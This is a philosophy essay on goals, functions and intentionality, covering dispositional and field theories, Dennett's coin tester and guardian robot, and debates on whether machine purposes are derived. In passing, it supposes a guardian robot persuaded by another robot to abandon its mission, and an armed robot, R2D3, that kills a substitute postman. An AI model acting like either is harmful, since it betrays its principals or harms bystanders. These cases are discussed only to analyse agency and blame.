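
Tugby shows that a definition based on what the cat would do, as well as what it does, also fails. Under this definition, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch one, by persistent means, if a mouse appeared. It fails in ways similar to defining a fragile thing as one that would break if struck.

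Suppose that whenever a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would put down some salmon, and the cat would forget about the mouse. The cat would not catch the mouse, even though it was crouching there to catch one. We could try to rule out this case by requiring that the cat's state of mind stay the same. But that doesn't help with a bird of prey that is confused by strange shadows and regularly wounds prey it is trying to kill. If we judged the bird's goal by what it would do, we would wrongly conclude that its goal is to wound.

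The definition also attributes goals to the cat that it doesn't have. Scheffler observed that a cat crouching at a mousehole would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't crouching there to get cream. A supporter of the theory could test this by blocking the hole while the cat watches. If the cat walks away, the crouching had something to do with the hole, which would rule out cream as the goal. But the cat might still be after anything small that could come out.

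Similar tests can separate some of a thermostat's possible goals. Putting a warm lamp beside a thermostat set to 20 °C would show whether it is directed at the temperature of the room or only that of its own metal strip. The lamp keeps the strip warm, so the heater stays off and the room gets cold. The thermostat is therefore directed at the temperature of its strip, which is usually close to that of the room, much as the plankton track light that usually accompanies safety.

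Woodfield considered a general way to repair the theory, which was to add that the system would reach its goal if there were no obstacles. But as Tugby points out, nobody can list every possible obstacle. And if an obstacle is just whatever stops the system from reaching the outcome, the definition fits every system and every outcome, because any system would reach any outcome unless something stopped it.

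Tugby suggests that these definitions fail because they reverse the order of explanation, though he doesn't claim to have proved that no such definition could work. On his view, being directed at a goal is a real property of a system, a kind of power, and it explains what the system would do rather than being made up of facts about what it would do. A wine glass has the power to break even if it never leaves the cupboard. Similarly, a cat can have the power of being directed at mice even if no mouse ever comes.

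This theory handles failure well, but Tugby admits that impossible goals remain a puzzle for it. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. Mathematicians later proved this impossible, so it is odd to say that those people had a power to do it. The theory also gives no way to find out which power a silent, crouching cat has. On the question of where goals come from, though, Tugby's view and the one he criticizes largely agree. Both place the goal in the system as it is now, and neither requires a system to have a designer in order to have a goal.

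### What guides a torpedo

Babcock and McShea treat plasticity and persistence as signs of goal-directedness, not as its definition, and ask how a system comes to have them. Their answer, field theory, is that a surrounding field guides the system, as the Milky Way guides the dung beetle. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound that a ship's engines spread through the water. The torpedo can start from anywhere within range of the sound, and if a current drags it sideways, it can still detect the sound and turn back toward the ship as long as it remains in range. The torpedo needs its electronics, but they contain no information about where the ship is, which has to come from the sound.

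The sound of the ship's engines guides the torpedo throughout its run, and if the crew stop the engines, the torpedo has nothing to steer by. The designer's wishes explain why the torpedo can detect sound and steer, but they don't guide it once it is in the water.

Babcock and McShea sometimes mix present guidance with past origins. They say that chemical gradients guide the cells of a growing embryo, but also that natural selection provides the "ultimate guidance" because it shaped those gradients. On their view, selection guides the whole species over a much longer time. But the selection that acted on an embryo's ancestors can't correct a cell that goes astray today, as a gradient can. For that embryo, past selection is a source, like the torpedo's designer.

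The field doesn't determine the goal, either. If an engineer swaps two wires in a homing torpedo, it can turn away from the noise of a ship's engine instead of toward it, even though the water and the sound are the same. Babcock and McShea discuss a similar case, an organism that moves toward light at one stage of its life and away from it at another because a gene switches on or off. They say this involves two goal-directed systems, with light guiding the organism's movement and something else, probably a chemical gradient, guiding the switch.

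That may be right about the organism, but it doesn't carry over to a thermostat. The air in the room affects how warm the strip is, but the dial sets the target at 20 °C, and someone may have turned it last winter and then forgotten about it. To know what the thermostat is directed at, we have to look at its setting as well as its surroundings.

### Reading goals off behaviour

All of these tests are ways to infer a goal from what a system does or would do. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) investigated how much anyone could learn from such tests. They asked, in mathematical terms, which systems an observer can consistently treat as if they had beliefs and goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what something will do by treating it this way.

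In this framework, a system receives one of a finite number of signals at each moment and performs one of a finite number of actions. The observer knows how the system would respond to any sequence of signals, or the probability of each response if it sometimes acts at random. To interpret the system, the observer describes an imaginary world that receives the actions and sends back the signals. An event called "success" may occur at some moments in this world, and the system may not be able to detect it. The imaginary world represents both what the system "believes" about its surroundings and what it is "trying" to do. The interpretation is allowed if no other way of behaving would give the system a better chance of at least one success in that world.

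Every system has at least one allowed interpretation. For example, we can interpret any system as acting in a world where success never happens, whatever it does. No behaviour can do better than any other there, so every behaviour is as good as possible. We learn nothing about the system from such a trivial interpretation.

A more demanding interpretation would make the system's behaviour the only best one. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists for exactly those systems that never act at random. For any such system, they imagine a world in which doing anything else would make success impossible.

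To see how this works, imagine a world that sends signals at random, so that any sequence of them might come up. At each moment, a system that has always acted as our thermostat would act has a 50% chance of success. After one different action, it can never succeed again. The thermostat is then certain to succeed sooner or later. A system that acts differently for the first time at the third moment has had only two chances, so its probability of success is

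1 − (1/2)² = 3/4

Any other departure also makes success less than certain, so the thermostat's behaviour is the only best one. The same method works for a rock that does nothing, if we imagine a world in which any movement ruins its chances of success. The method fails for random systems because a random mix of two actions can't do better than both of them. If tossing a coin to choose between turning left and turning right is best, always turning left is just as good.

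The result shows that we can't identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is the best way to reach some goal, since a rock also passes that check. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because the observer in the proof already knows everything the system would do.

McGregor and colleagues say they have not shown that all interpretations are equally good. We learn little, for example, from interpreting a rock as believing that it must keep still or fail. They say their framework cannot yet identify the more natural or useful interpretations, and they suspect that the answer may lie in the limits of a system's memory and other abilities.

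The miscalibrated thermostat is a small example of the problem. We can say that its goal is 23 degrees and it is right about how warm the room is, or that its goal is 20 degrees and it believes the room is three degrees cooler than it is. Both descriptions fit everything it does. Supporters of the system-property theory choose 23 because the thermostat holds that temperature in its actual surroundings, whereas McGregor and colleagues don't take those surroundings into account. Another reason to choose 23 is that the supposed false belief affects nothing else the thermostat does, so it explains nothing that the simpler description doesn't.

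That reason goes beyond fit with behaviour, as any good reason for choosing between interpretations must. We might prefer the simplest interpretation, or open the machine and see how it works. Either method would give the same answer for a thermostat and for an exact copy of it that came together by accident. Someone who thinks history matters could propose instead that the maker's plan decides, in which case the goal is 20 degrees and the thermostat always misreads the room's temperature. But the goal would still belong to the thermostat, just as a sunburn belongs to the sunbather even though the sun must have caused it.

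## A vending machine moved to Panama: functions that depend on history and use

A maker's wishes more plausibly determine what a thermostat is for than which temperature it is directed at. Dennett gave an example in which people's intentions seem to determine what a machine is for, and its function changes even though nothing inside it does.

An American soft-drink machine contains a coin tester. Its designers wanted it to accept US quarters and reject everything else. It responds to a coin's size, weight and metal, but not to the design on its face. Like every coin tester, it makes mistakes: it sometimes rejects a good quarter, and it accepts some slugs, which are worthless discs with the right physical properties. Physics explains why it accepts slugs in the same way it explains why it accepts quarters. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the people who designed, own and use the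 machine want it to take quarters.

Now someone ships the tester to Panama and fits it to a drinks machine there. Panama's quarter-balboa looks different from a US quarter, but Dennett had it from a coin dealer that standard vending machines could not tell the two apart if the balboa dated from 1966 to 1984. American mints had struck those coins from the same stock as quarters. The tester therefore accepts quarter-balboas without any adjustment. (Panamanians use US money too, but suppose that the machine's new owner wants only balboas.)

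| Coin | What the tester does | In the United States | In Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Accepts it | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts it | Mistake | Correct |
| Slug | Accepts it | Mistake | Mistake |

The tester does the same things in both countries, but accepting a particular coin can be a mistake in one and correct in the other. If the Panamanian government had ordered a balboa tester from the same factory, that device could have been physically identical to the old one.

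### How the tester got to Panama

Dennett thought that the tester's function depended on how it came to be in Panama. Suppose the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chooses it because it can detect quarter-balboas. Then detecting them is its function from the start, and accepting the first one is correct. Dennett imagined that the tester has a counter, which reads 1,435,792 after ten years of work in the United States, and that nobody resets it. On his view, this history of accepting quarters makes no difference once the new owner chooses the tester for a new job.

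Suppose instead that a clerk sends the tester to Panama by mistake, or that it ends up there by coincidence. In both cases, Dennett said, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa would mean nothing. But someone able to use the tester might see its value at once, and from then on its acceptances would count as detecting balboas.

That verdict on the first coin is debatable. The tester's designers made it to detect US quarters, and nobody has given it another job yet. We could just as well say that it is still a quarter tester and has made a mistake, as it would have if a tourist had used the same coin in Ohio. On either view, the tester gets its new function when somebody chooses it for the new job. Being able to do the job isn't enough, because the tester already had that ability in Ohio.

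The franchise holder did not help design or make the tester, but its new function comes from her. So even when intentions determine what a thing is for, they can be the intentions of someone other than its maker.

Dennett used the example in a wider argument that the meaning of human thoughts is no more "original" than the meaning of a machine's states. His judgments about the coin tester don't depend on that argument, and he expected his opponents to accept them.

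### Wright's formula and Millikan's proper functions

In 1973 Wright proposed a formula that gives much the same verdicts. As Tugby quotes it, the function of X is Z if:

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because of the sound, so pumping is the heart's function. Similarly, the franchise holder's tester is in her drinks machine because it accepts quarter-balboas. The tester the clerk sent by mistake is there because of the clerk's error, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

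Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate, but also discusses a case in which Wright's formula fails. A small rock in a stream holds up a larger one, and the larger one keeps the current from washing the small one away. The small rock is there because it holds up the larger rock, but nobody would call this its function.

Broken things also cause trouble. If a can opener has never opened a can, it can't be in the drawer because it opens cans. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that even when a designed part works, it is there because the designer believed it would work, not because it does.

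Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a definition that avoids both problems. Roughly, a thing has F as a proper function if it meets one of two conditions:

- It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F.
- It is the product of something that had the job of getting F done, and that normally does this job by producing things of this kind.

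Hearts meet the first condition because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and pass on the genes for hearts. The small rock meets neither condition.

Millikan calls functions of the second sort "derived", and they allow inventions to have functions. *Rethinking Biological Functions* raises the newly invented gadget as a problem for theories that base functions on natural selection, because a gadget can clearly be for something even though natural selection didn't produce it. Millikan's answer starts from intentions, which she thinks have proper functions themselves. The function of an intention to open cans is to get cans open. If an inventor builds a gadget to carry out that intention, it gets the function of opening cans, even if it is unlike any earlier can opener or doesn't work.

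The implications of Millikan's definition are less clear for the coin tester in Panama. Dennett thought the tester would acquire a new proper function when the franchise holder chose it. But both conditions, at least in this rough form, are about how a thing originated, and the tester was made in an American factory by people who had no interest in balboas.

### Making something without changing it

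A theory based on makers' intentions can fill this gap. Juvshik (2021), in *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, argues that something is a chair only if somebody meant to make a chair and succeeded, and that the same is true of every other kind of artifact. On this view, the maker's intention helps cause the chair and is also part of what makes it a chair, so a chair-shaped object that nobody intended would not be one. By contrast, if a woman plants an acorn, her intention helps cause the oak, but an oak from an acorn that a squirrel buried would be just as much an oak.

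Juvshik also thinks that people can make an artifact without altering anything. Someone who finds driftwood and takes it home to hold wine bottles has made a wine rack. In the same way, the franchise holder could turn a quarter tester into a balboa tester without physically changing it. Function surely defines this kind of artifact, though Juvshik doesn't claim that it defines every kind.

The intention has to exist before or during the making, but the artifact can outlast it, as when a carpenter dies and her chairs are still chairs.

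### Malfunction

Millikan looks to the past mainly because things can fail to do what they are for. A can opener may be so defective that it won't open a can however hard you force it. Opening cans is still its function, but nobody could discover this from what it does or would do now. In Tugby's example, neither a badly diseased heart nor a wooden spoon can pump blood, but only the heart is defective.

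Millikan argues that resembling working can openers is neither enough nor necessary to make the dud a can opener. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and a can opener of a wholly new design may resemble no earlier one. It also doesn't help to say that most things of a kind do what that kind is for, because most mating displays may well fail to attract a mate.

Another suggestion is that a thing's function is what it would do under normal conditions. Millikan asks which conditions count as normal. They can't be the conditions under which the thing works properly, because working properly just means performing its function. They can't be average conditions either. If someone threw every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, and Millikan supposes that Amos would explode in a vacuum. She concludes that normal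 conditions for a mouse must have something to do with the past conditions in which mice's behaviour helped them to survive.

This is a good argument that malfunction requires a standard from outside the thing's present behaviour. A jammed coin tester and a brick both accept no coins, but only the tester is malfunctioning. The standard need not always come from the past, though. For its present owner, the jammed tester is broken because she wants it to accept coins now. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker allowed for both past and present standards. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) reports her view that an artifact's malfunctioning depends on the intentions of its designers or its users.

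### Cummins's causal roles

On Cummins's theory, a part's function is whatever it can do that helps to explain something the whole system can do, regardless of the part's history or anyone's intentions. We can explain how an assembly line makes cars by saying what each worker does and in what order, and each worker's function is the task named in that explanation. Likewise, we can explain how a drinks machine sells drinks partly by saying that the tester lets through discs of a certain size, weight and metal. That description works equally well in Ohio and Panama, so it gives us no basis for calling it a mistake when the tester accepts a disc.

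Cummins's theory also doesn't allow for a part that can't perform its function, because he held that anything with the function of pumping must be capable of pumping. In a footnote he allowed that we may properly call preventing accidents an artifact's function, even if it can't prevent any, when that is what its designers intended. He set this usage aside because the things whose functions scientists most want to analyse, such as brains and societies, either have no designers or may not work as anyone intended.

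Cummins and Millikan may therefore be answering different questions. Tugby takes up a distinction between asking why a part is there and asking what it does for the system. Millikan makes a similar point about clouds, which function as rain producers in the water cycle but aren't *for* anything.

### Sundials and moose heads

Cummins thought that use could give something a function that its origin had not. In his example, a large piece of stone fell from an ancient building as it went to ruin, landed on a mosaic of the zodiac and stuck there. The stone casts a shadow on the mosaic like the pointer of a sundial, and local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. Cummins said that telling the time is now the stone's function, but that the shadow doesn't explain why the stone is there.

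A defender of Wright's formula could answer that the stone is *still* there because it tells the time, since the local people might otherwise have carted it off to build a barn. But if the stone were too heavy to move, it would be there whether or not it told the time, and it would still seem to be for telling the time.

*Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that functional analysis mainly serves to explain what a system can do, but objects that he goes too far in treating a thing's origins as irrelevant to its function. The sundial shows only that a thing can get a function after it comes into existence, as the coin tester did, not that origins are always irrelevant.

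Not every use gives a thing a new function. Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, describes a stuffed moose head that functions as a hat rack and occasionally holds coats and umbrellas. It is really a decoration, and holding hats is the function of the hat rack. Likewise, the tourist who buys a drink in Ohio with a quarter-balboa uses the tester to accept a balboa but doesn't make it a balboa tester. The local people's use of the stone seems different because it is regular and shared, but no exact number of uses turns an improvised hat rack into a real one.

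### Designers against users

Sometimes an object's designer and its user want different things from it. Dennett thought the designer's intentions didn't decide what the object is for. Vermaas and colleagues recount his examples of someone who buys an old-fashioned iron as a doorstop and someone who anchors a boat with a large mainframe computer. They also point out that he wasn't consistent, because when he discussed how to predict what a chess computer would do, he seemed to rely on knowledge of how its developers had designed it.

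Vermaas and colleagues conclude that we can treat something as designed in two ways. We can assume only that its parts have functions, or we can also assume that a designer gave the parts those functions for reasons. They argue that people use both when they describe artifacts.

It isn't obvious that either the designer's purpose or the user's must always take priority. An iron that no longer heats is useless for ironing but may be an excellent doorstop. If the coin tester's maker says it is taking foreign coins and the franchise holder says it is working perfectly, they can both be right. A court deciding whether the factory sold a faulty product would need to know what the factory made it to do, while a repairer in Panama would need to know what the present owner wants it to do.

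### Functions without goals

The franchise holder chose the tester to accept quarter-balboas, and her choice is part of what gives it that function. So someone who explains the function by citing her choice does not commit the genetic fallacy. The function still belongs to the tester, in the sense that the tester is what is for accepting balboas.

The coin tester has a function but no goal. If a coin sticks halfway down, the tester doesn't find another way to test it, and if a mint changes the metal in its coins, the tester doesn't adjust. Someone has to fix it. So a successful argument about the tester's function doesn't yet establish anything about systems that pursue goals.

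On the system-property theory, a thermostat that keeps a wine cellar at 12 °C has a goal as well as a function. If the owner drinks the last of the wine and starts using the cellar to ripen cheese, which needs the same temperature, the thermostat's function changes from preserving wine to ripening cheese, but it is still directed at 12 °C. Anyone who tested it by opening the cellar door would get the same result as before.

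The cellar example assumes that we can identify goals by such tests, so it doesn't prove that goals are independent of history. Millikan would object to that assumption. She points out that we classify hunting and fleeing by their purpose and not by what they achieve, so a cat that catches nothing is still hunting. She thinks the right sort of history settles the purpose of such behaviour too. On her view, feedback and persistence are only signs of purpose, as red litmus paper is a sign of acid. A drawback of this view is that it implies an accidental double of a person would have no purposes.

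Millikan's argument is serious because goals that are never reached are a real difficulty for the system-property theory. But the argument is about goals themselves, and its conclusion does not follow from the coin tester alone.

### Getting functions from goals

Tugby holds the goal-contribution theory, which says that things perform functions by contributing to a system's goals. Nagel and the philosopher Christopher Boorse also held versions of it.

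This explains why the tester's function changes in Panama. The franchise holder's goal is to sell drinks for balboas, and the tester now contributes to that goal. The theory also explains why the sundial has a function although nobody designed it, and why clouds have none, provided that the water cycle has no goal. It also implies that the tester the clerk sent by mistake performs a function when it accepts its first balboa, if this helps a thirsty customer get a drink, though Dennett said that this first acceptance would mean nothing.

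A thing can perform a function once without having that function. In one of Boorse's examples, a soldier's pocketbook stops a bullet, but stopping bullets isn't what pocketbooks are for. Boorse thought the difference depended largely on how often a thing makes the contribution. Frequency explains the pocketbook but not the tester that the franchise holder has just installed, which already seems to be for accepting balboas although it hasn't accepted any. Bourgeois (2014), in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts*, also thinks the goal-contribution theory needs a better account of this difference, and develops a revised version called Assigned Contribution theory.

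To explain malfunction, Boorse compared a thing with others of its type. A heart that doesn't beat is defective because hearts typically do beat. But a pandemic that stopped most hearts would not make beating abnormal. Boorse answered by counting what hearts have done over a longer period, which Tugby says seems to be anything from two lifetimes to a thousand years. This brings history back into the theory, though only as a record of what is typical.

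A single can opener of a new design that has never worked has no such record. A supporter of the theory could say that its function comes from the inventor's goal of opening cans. That intention would then matter because it is a goal, so we would still need to know whether having a goal depends on the past.

The goal-contribution theory also doesn't limit the relevant goals to those of people. Tugby is willing to count thermostats as goal-directed systems, whose metal strips have the function of gauging temperature. The strip in the thermostat that holds 23 °C would then have a function that nobody intended it to have.

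## A robot built to protect a sleeping person: are a made thing's purposes only borrowed?

The coin tester has a function but doesn't pursue any goal, so it is a poor test case for whether a machine could have purposes of its own. Dennett also imagined a much better one.

Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way to live that long is to lie unconscious in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four centuries. Your children will die long before then, and you can't count on distant descendants to care about you, so you have to build something that will look after the capsule.

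You could build a fixed station at a site with plenty of water and sunlight, but it couldn't move if someone decided to put a freeway through it. Dennett compared this option to a plant. The other option, which he compared to an animal, is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for new sources of energy.

You can't steer the robot while you are unconscious, so it will have to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have the same idea, your robot will meet rival robots that need the same energy, fresh water and lubricants. It should be able to judge quickly, if roughly, whether to compete with them or form an alliance. It will also set itself lesser goals that serve its main one, and some may take a century. For example, it might spend decades damming a river to run a generator.

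The plan could still go wrong. Dennett pointed out that another robot might persuade yours to abandon its mission and serve a different one.

You are both the source and the beneficiary of the robot's mission. People disagree about whether the robot is the subject, meaning that protecting you is the robot's goal as well as yours.

### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

Philosophers usually discuss this in terms of intentionality, which means aboutness. A belief is about something, and a desire is for something. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right, and derived intentionality is aboutness that it has only through the minds of its makers or users. Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, calls the original kind "intrinsic" and explains the distinction with three examples:

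- A person who has had nothing to drink all day is thirsty. The thirst is a real mental state that involves a desire to drink, so it has intrinsic intentionality.
- A lawn that nobody has watered for a week is "thirsty". This is only a figure of speech, so the lawn's intentionality is merely *as-if*.
- The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". It really does mean that, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is derived.

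For Searle, as-if intentionality is only a way of talking about things that have no intentionality, as when we say that a thermostat "perceives" a change in temperature. He thinks that anyone who rejects the distinction between as-if and real intentionality will have to credit everything with a mind, because even a dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth.

By these definitions, a map of nearby rivers in the robot's memory could have derived intentionality, as a paper map does. But if the robot has no mind, its desire to protect you is as-if, like the lawn's thirst. People who call a machine's goals "derived" often seem to mean that they are as-if. These are different complaints, since a machine that has no goal can't have gotten one from its maker.

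### Reasons for doubting artifacts

Searle, Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske all thought that an ordinary artifact has at most derived intentionality, but they had different reasons.

Searle's best-known argument is that running a program isn't enough for understanding. He imagines someone who knows no Chinese locked in a room with Chinese symbols and a program for answering questions in Chinese. The answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but the person would not understand a word of them. A computer running the same program has nothing the person lacks, so it wouldn't understand them either.

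Searle gave another reason in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). We define computers by their 0s and 1s, but a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only if somebody treats it as one. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of its molecules matched the program's structure. Searle allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought the symbols would still depend on an outside interpreter.

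This second reason has little force against the guardian robot. Searle himself contrasts computers with thermostats, which we define by their physical effects. Carrying a capsule out of a bulldozer's path is also a physical effect, and it happens whether or not anyone interprets the robot's voltages as 0s and 1s.

Fodor's reason came from language. He was prepared to accept that English words have meaning only because we intend to express our thoughts with them, and that only mental states have meaning in the first instance. He called Dennett's vending machine example irrelevant because he thought Searle was right about artifacts like that. But the robot isn't much like a word, since nobody uses its internal states to express a thought, so Fodor would need a further reason to treat the two alike.

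Dretske argued that if a machine's symbols have meaning only because we assign it, that meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does. Suppose an engineer's notes label one of the robot's memory cells "water", and a colleague changes the label to "oil". The robot will behave exactly as before. But if the cell switches on near water and makes the robot stop to refill its tanks, that connection affects what the robot does, regardless of the label.

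Dretske told Dennett that an artifact could acquire original intentionality, though it could not have it when it was first made. He said the guardian robot would probably acquire some by learning from its surroundings.

### The parity argument

Dennett's main target was the simpler view that no artifact can ever have more than derived intentionality, however sophisticated it is. He argued that anyone who holds this view should say the same about people. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Like the sleeper in the capsule, genes can't find food or run from danger, and they last only if something else does this for them. We can set out the argument in three steps:

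1. If a thing owes its design to a process that shaped it to serve something else's ends, then its purposes are only derived.
2. Natural selection shaped human beings to preserve their genes.
3. So human purposes are only derived.

The comparison also covers disobedience. The robot might abandon the sleeper, just as people use contraception or take vows of celibacy, neither of which helps spread their genes.

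Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, objects that the argument depends on disputed biology. Our intentionality can derive from natural selection only if selection helps to explain it. Sober's side in the debate about giraffes' necks holds that mutation and inheritance produce traits, and that selection merely eliminates some of the animals. If that side is right, selection may not explain our intentionality. Nanay adds that one of Sober's claims doesn't undermine Dennett's argument. Even if selection can't explain why you in particular have a mind, it might explain why minds are common in the human population, which is all Dennett needs.

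Nanay also points out that a thing can be explained by something else without being derived from it. That seems right. A girl may want to be a vet because of a television series, but we wouldn't call her ambition "only derived" for that reason.

Someone who uses step 1 to dismiss the robot's purposes as borrowed, but thinks human purposes are original, has to accept step 3, reject step 2 because natural selection has no ends for us to serve, or give up step 1.

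### If all purposes are derived

Dennett accepted step 3. He thought a shopping list in someone's head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, because what the items mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes. Our purposes come from natural selection, which doesn't get its purposes from anything else. If anything deserves to be called original, he said, it is natural selection, although it has no foresight and represents nothing.

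Dennett also accepted that, on his view, when the evidence supports two accounts of a mechanism's purpose equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. For example, a frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. We could say that the frog's eye wrongly signalled a fly, or that it correctly signalled a small dark moving thing and the mistake came later. He thought the same was true of human thoughts. Millikan shares his evolutionary starting point but not all his conclusions about meaning. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* traces their disagreement to Dennett's view that we always have to interpret purposes, whether nature's or a person's, and that interpretation always leaves some freedom.

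A man who runs into a burning house to rescue his daughter has a purpose of his own, if anyone does. If Dennett is right, that purpose is derived, so the robot's purpose could also be derived and still be its own.

Dennett still has to distinguish a shopper from a shopping list, and he can do so by looking at what each is capable of. He discusses a newly hatched cuckoo that rolls the other eggs out of the nest. There is a good reason for this, since the other chicks would compete for the adoptive parents' attention, but the cuckoo surely has no inkling of it. A cold-blooded murderer, by contrast, knows what he is doing and why. Dennett thought that there were many degrees between the two, and that we would have to investigate how far the reason was the young cuckoo's own. We already know where the cuckoo's behaviour came from, so we would need to find out what cuckoos can learn, notice and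 represent.

### If natural selection has no aims

Fodor and Searle would reject step 2. On their view, natural selection has no purposes, so ours can't derive from it.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. The zinnias that fetch the best prices also have elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, not roots, because price is what she has in mind. If nearly all the small dark specks around a pond are flies, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at specks will do equally well, and natural selection has no breeder's intention to settle which trait it favours. Genes have no preferences either, and Fodor concludes that "Mother Nature is a fiction".

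Searle likewise thinks Darwin's great contribution was to remove purpose from biology. A hormone called auxin turns a plant's leaves toward the sun, and plants that turn this way are more likely to survive. People used to call survival the goal of the turning, but it is an effect. Searle says even the heart has no function apart from our interest in what it does.

In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett replies that Fodor has missed the best thing about Darwin's idea, which is that it explains how meaning can develop in small steps from things that have none. He agrees that natural selection doesn't represent anything, but he thinks it can still favour a trait for one reason and not another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood.

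Even if Fodor and Searle are right about this, step 1 has strange results. Suppose archaeologists proved that visitors from another planet had engineered the first humans to mine gold for them. The visitors had aims, so by step 1, everybody's purposes would be only derived. You might learn something surprising about why you get hungry, but the desire for lunch would still be yours. Many religious people already believe that someone designed them for a purpose, and few of them conclude that they have no purposes of their own.

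Fodor and Searle could say that our purposes would survive the archaeologists' discovery because of a feature we have now. That is a reasonable answer, but it requires them to give up step 1. A robot might have the same feature, and we would have to examine the robot to find out.

### Borrowed and inherited purposes

A car you borrow from your grandmother is still hers, while a car you inherit from her is yours, though both came from her. People call a purpose "derived" to mean either only that it came from somebody else or that it still belongs to somebody else. Step 1 goes from the first meaning to the second without a reason.

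The meaning of a French sentence is borrowed. If French speakers all began to use its words differently, the same printed sentence would mean something else. Functions can be borrowed too, as with the coin tester in Panama. Suppose people find the robot in 2200, fence it off and charge tourists to look at it. Attracting tourists may then become one of its functions. But if a bulldozer approaches, the robot will still break through the fence and carry the capsule away, and what people want at that time won't explain why.

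Or suppose the capsule fails in 2150 and the sleeper dies, but a faulty sensor still registers a heartbeat, so the robot keeps guarding the capsule and searching for energy. Nobody alive has the goal of protecting the sleeper, so if anything has that goal now, it is the robot. When someone blocks the door, the robot looks for another way out. This counts against the objection that it has only a function left, as a chair is still for sitting on after its carpenter dies. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know what it is working toward now, as well as what someone built it for.

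The robot's lesser goals are even harder to attribute to its builder. You never thought of damming a river, so the robot can't have borrowed that plan from you. You supplied the main goal that the dam serves, but an employer who sets a sales target doesn't own every plan the staff devise to reach it.

Rejecting step 1 shows only that having a builder doesn't settle whether the robot has purposes. Perhaps a robot can't have a goal, in which case it can't get one from its builder, just as something that can't own a car can't inherit one.

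### Consciousness in place of origin

The robot might lack intrinsic intentionality, which Searle thinks a state has only if it is conscious or could become conscious. He also thinks that brain processes cause consciousness.

He applies this even to things that nobody designed. On his view, a plant that turns toward the sun has no intentionality, and neither do some of our own reflexes. If you shake your head while reading, your eyes move the opposite way and keep the page steady. Searle says that fluid moving in the inner ear sets off nerve signals that move the eyes, and that nothing mental is involved, not even an unconscious rule. He calls the reflex's intentionality "as-if" even though it occurs in a human being.

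Searle also describes how scientists might look for consciousness in other animals. Suppose they discovered a feature of the nervous system, *x*, whose removal always made people unconscious and whose return woke them up. If monkeys and dogs had *x* and amoebae did not, scientists could reasonably use *x* to decide doubtful cases. If snakes had it and mites did not, then snakes would probably be conscious and mites probably not.

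The guardian robot would be harder to judge. Searle says that evidence of this kind can establish sufficient conditions for consciousness but not necessary ones, and he admits he can't prove his own table is unconscious. A robot without *x* might therefore be conscious in some other way. To make progress, we would have to study how its circuits work and what they can cause. The builder's plans would help only as a record of what the robot contains.

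The parity argument doesn't refute this view. Searle can say that people have purposes and the robot has none because people are conscious and the robot isn't. But then he doesn't need step 1. An unconscious robot would lack purposes even if nobody had built it, and being built would not deprive a robot with the right kind of consciousness of its purposes.

Supporters of the system-property theory will deny that pursuing a goal requires consciousness. They can answer Searle's point about the stone by saying that the stone, unlike the robot, isn't persistent. Searle would still say the robot only behaves as if it had a goal. The two sides disagree about what it takes to have a goal, but both look for the answer in the robot as it is now.

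### Berkich on machine agency

In *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, the philosopher Don Berkich asks a similar question about action. He discusses Susan Wolf's imaginary android, whose programmer controls everything it does from moment to moment, and compares it to the remotely operated vehicles used to explore the ocean floor. If the android plays a prank on you, it makes sense to be angry, because the prank is the operator's. This is a clear case of a machine whose apparent purposes belong to someone else, because someone else is controlling it.

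Nobody operates the guardian robot, so it is closer to another of Berkich's cases. Ted, a paranoid survivalist, rigs a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires when anyone opens his door. Later he builds an armed robot, R2D3, which compares people's faces with a database of friends. It adds a new friend whenever Ted opens the door and speaks to someone in a normal tone. The regular postman is in the database, but when he is ill one day, R2D3 kills his substitute.

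Berkich says that R2D3 belongs on the scrap heap and Ted in a secure psychiatric hospital, just as if the strings and pulleys had killed the man. He then argues that no machine can be an agent, because an agent must have original agency, anything that people design and program has only derived agency, and people must design and program every machine. He includes even machines that learn through reward and punishment, because he says their agency comes from whoever rewards and punishes them.

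Ted is to blame, but that doesn't show that R2D3 did nothing. If a man gives his four-year-old nephew a lighter and tells him to set fire to the curtains, we blame the man, but the boy still lit them. The claim about reward and punishment also proves too much, because it would apply to children, whose parents use both to bring them up. Berkich's premise about design applies the exclusion premise to agency instead of goals, and Ted's guilt doesn't support it.

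In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) is more cautious. He examines Baker's 1981 argument that acting requires intentions, and that forming intentions requires thinking of oneself in the first person. This is different from thinking about someone who happens to be oneself. For example, Oedipus could order a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer. Baker thought that no amount of programmed information could give a machine first-person thought.

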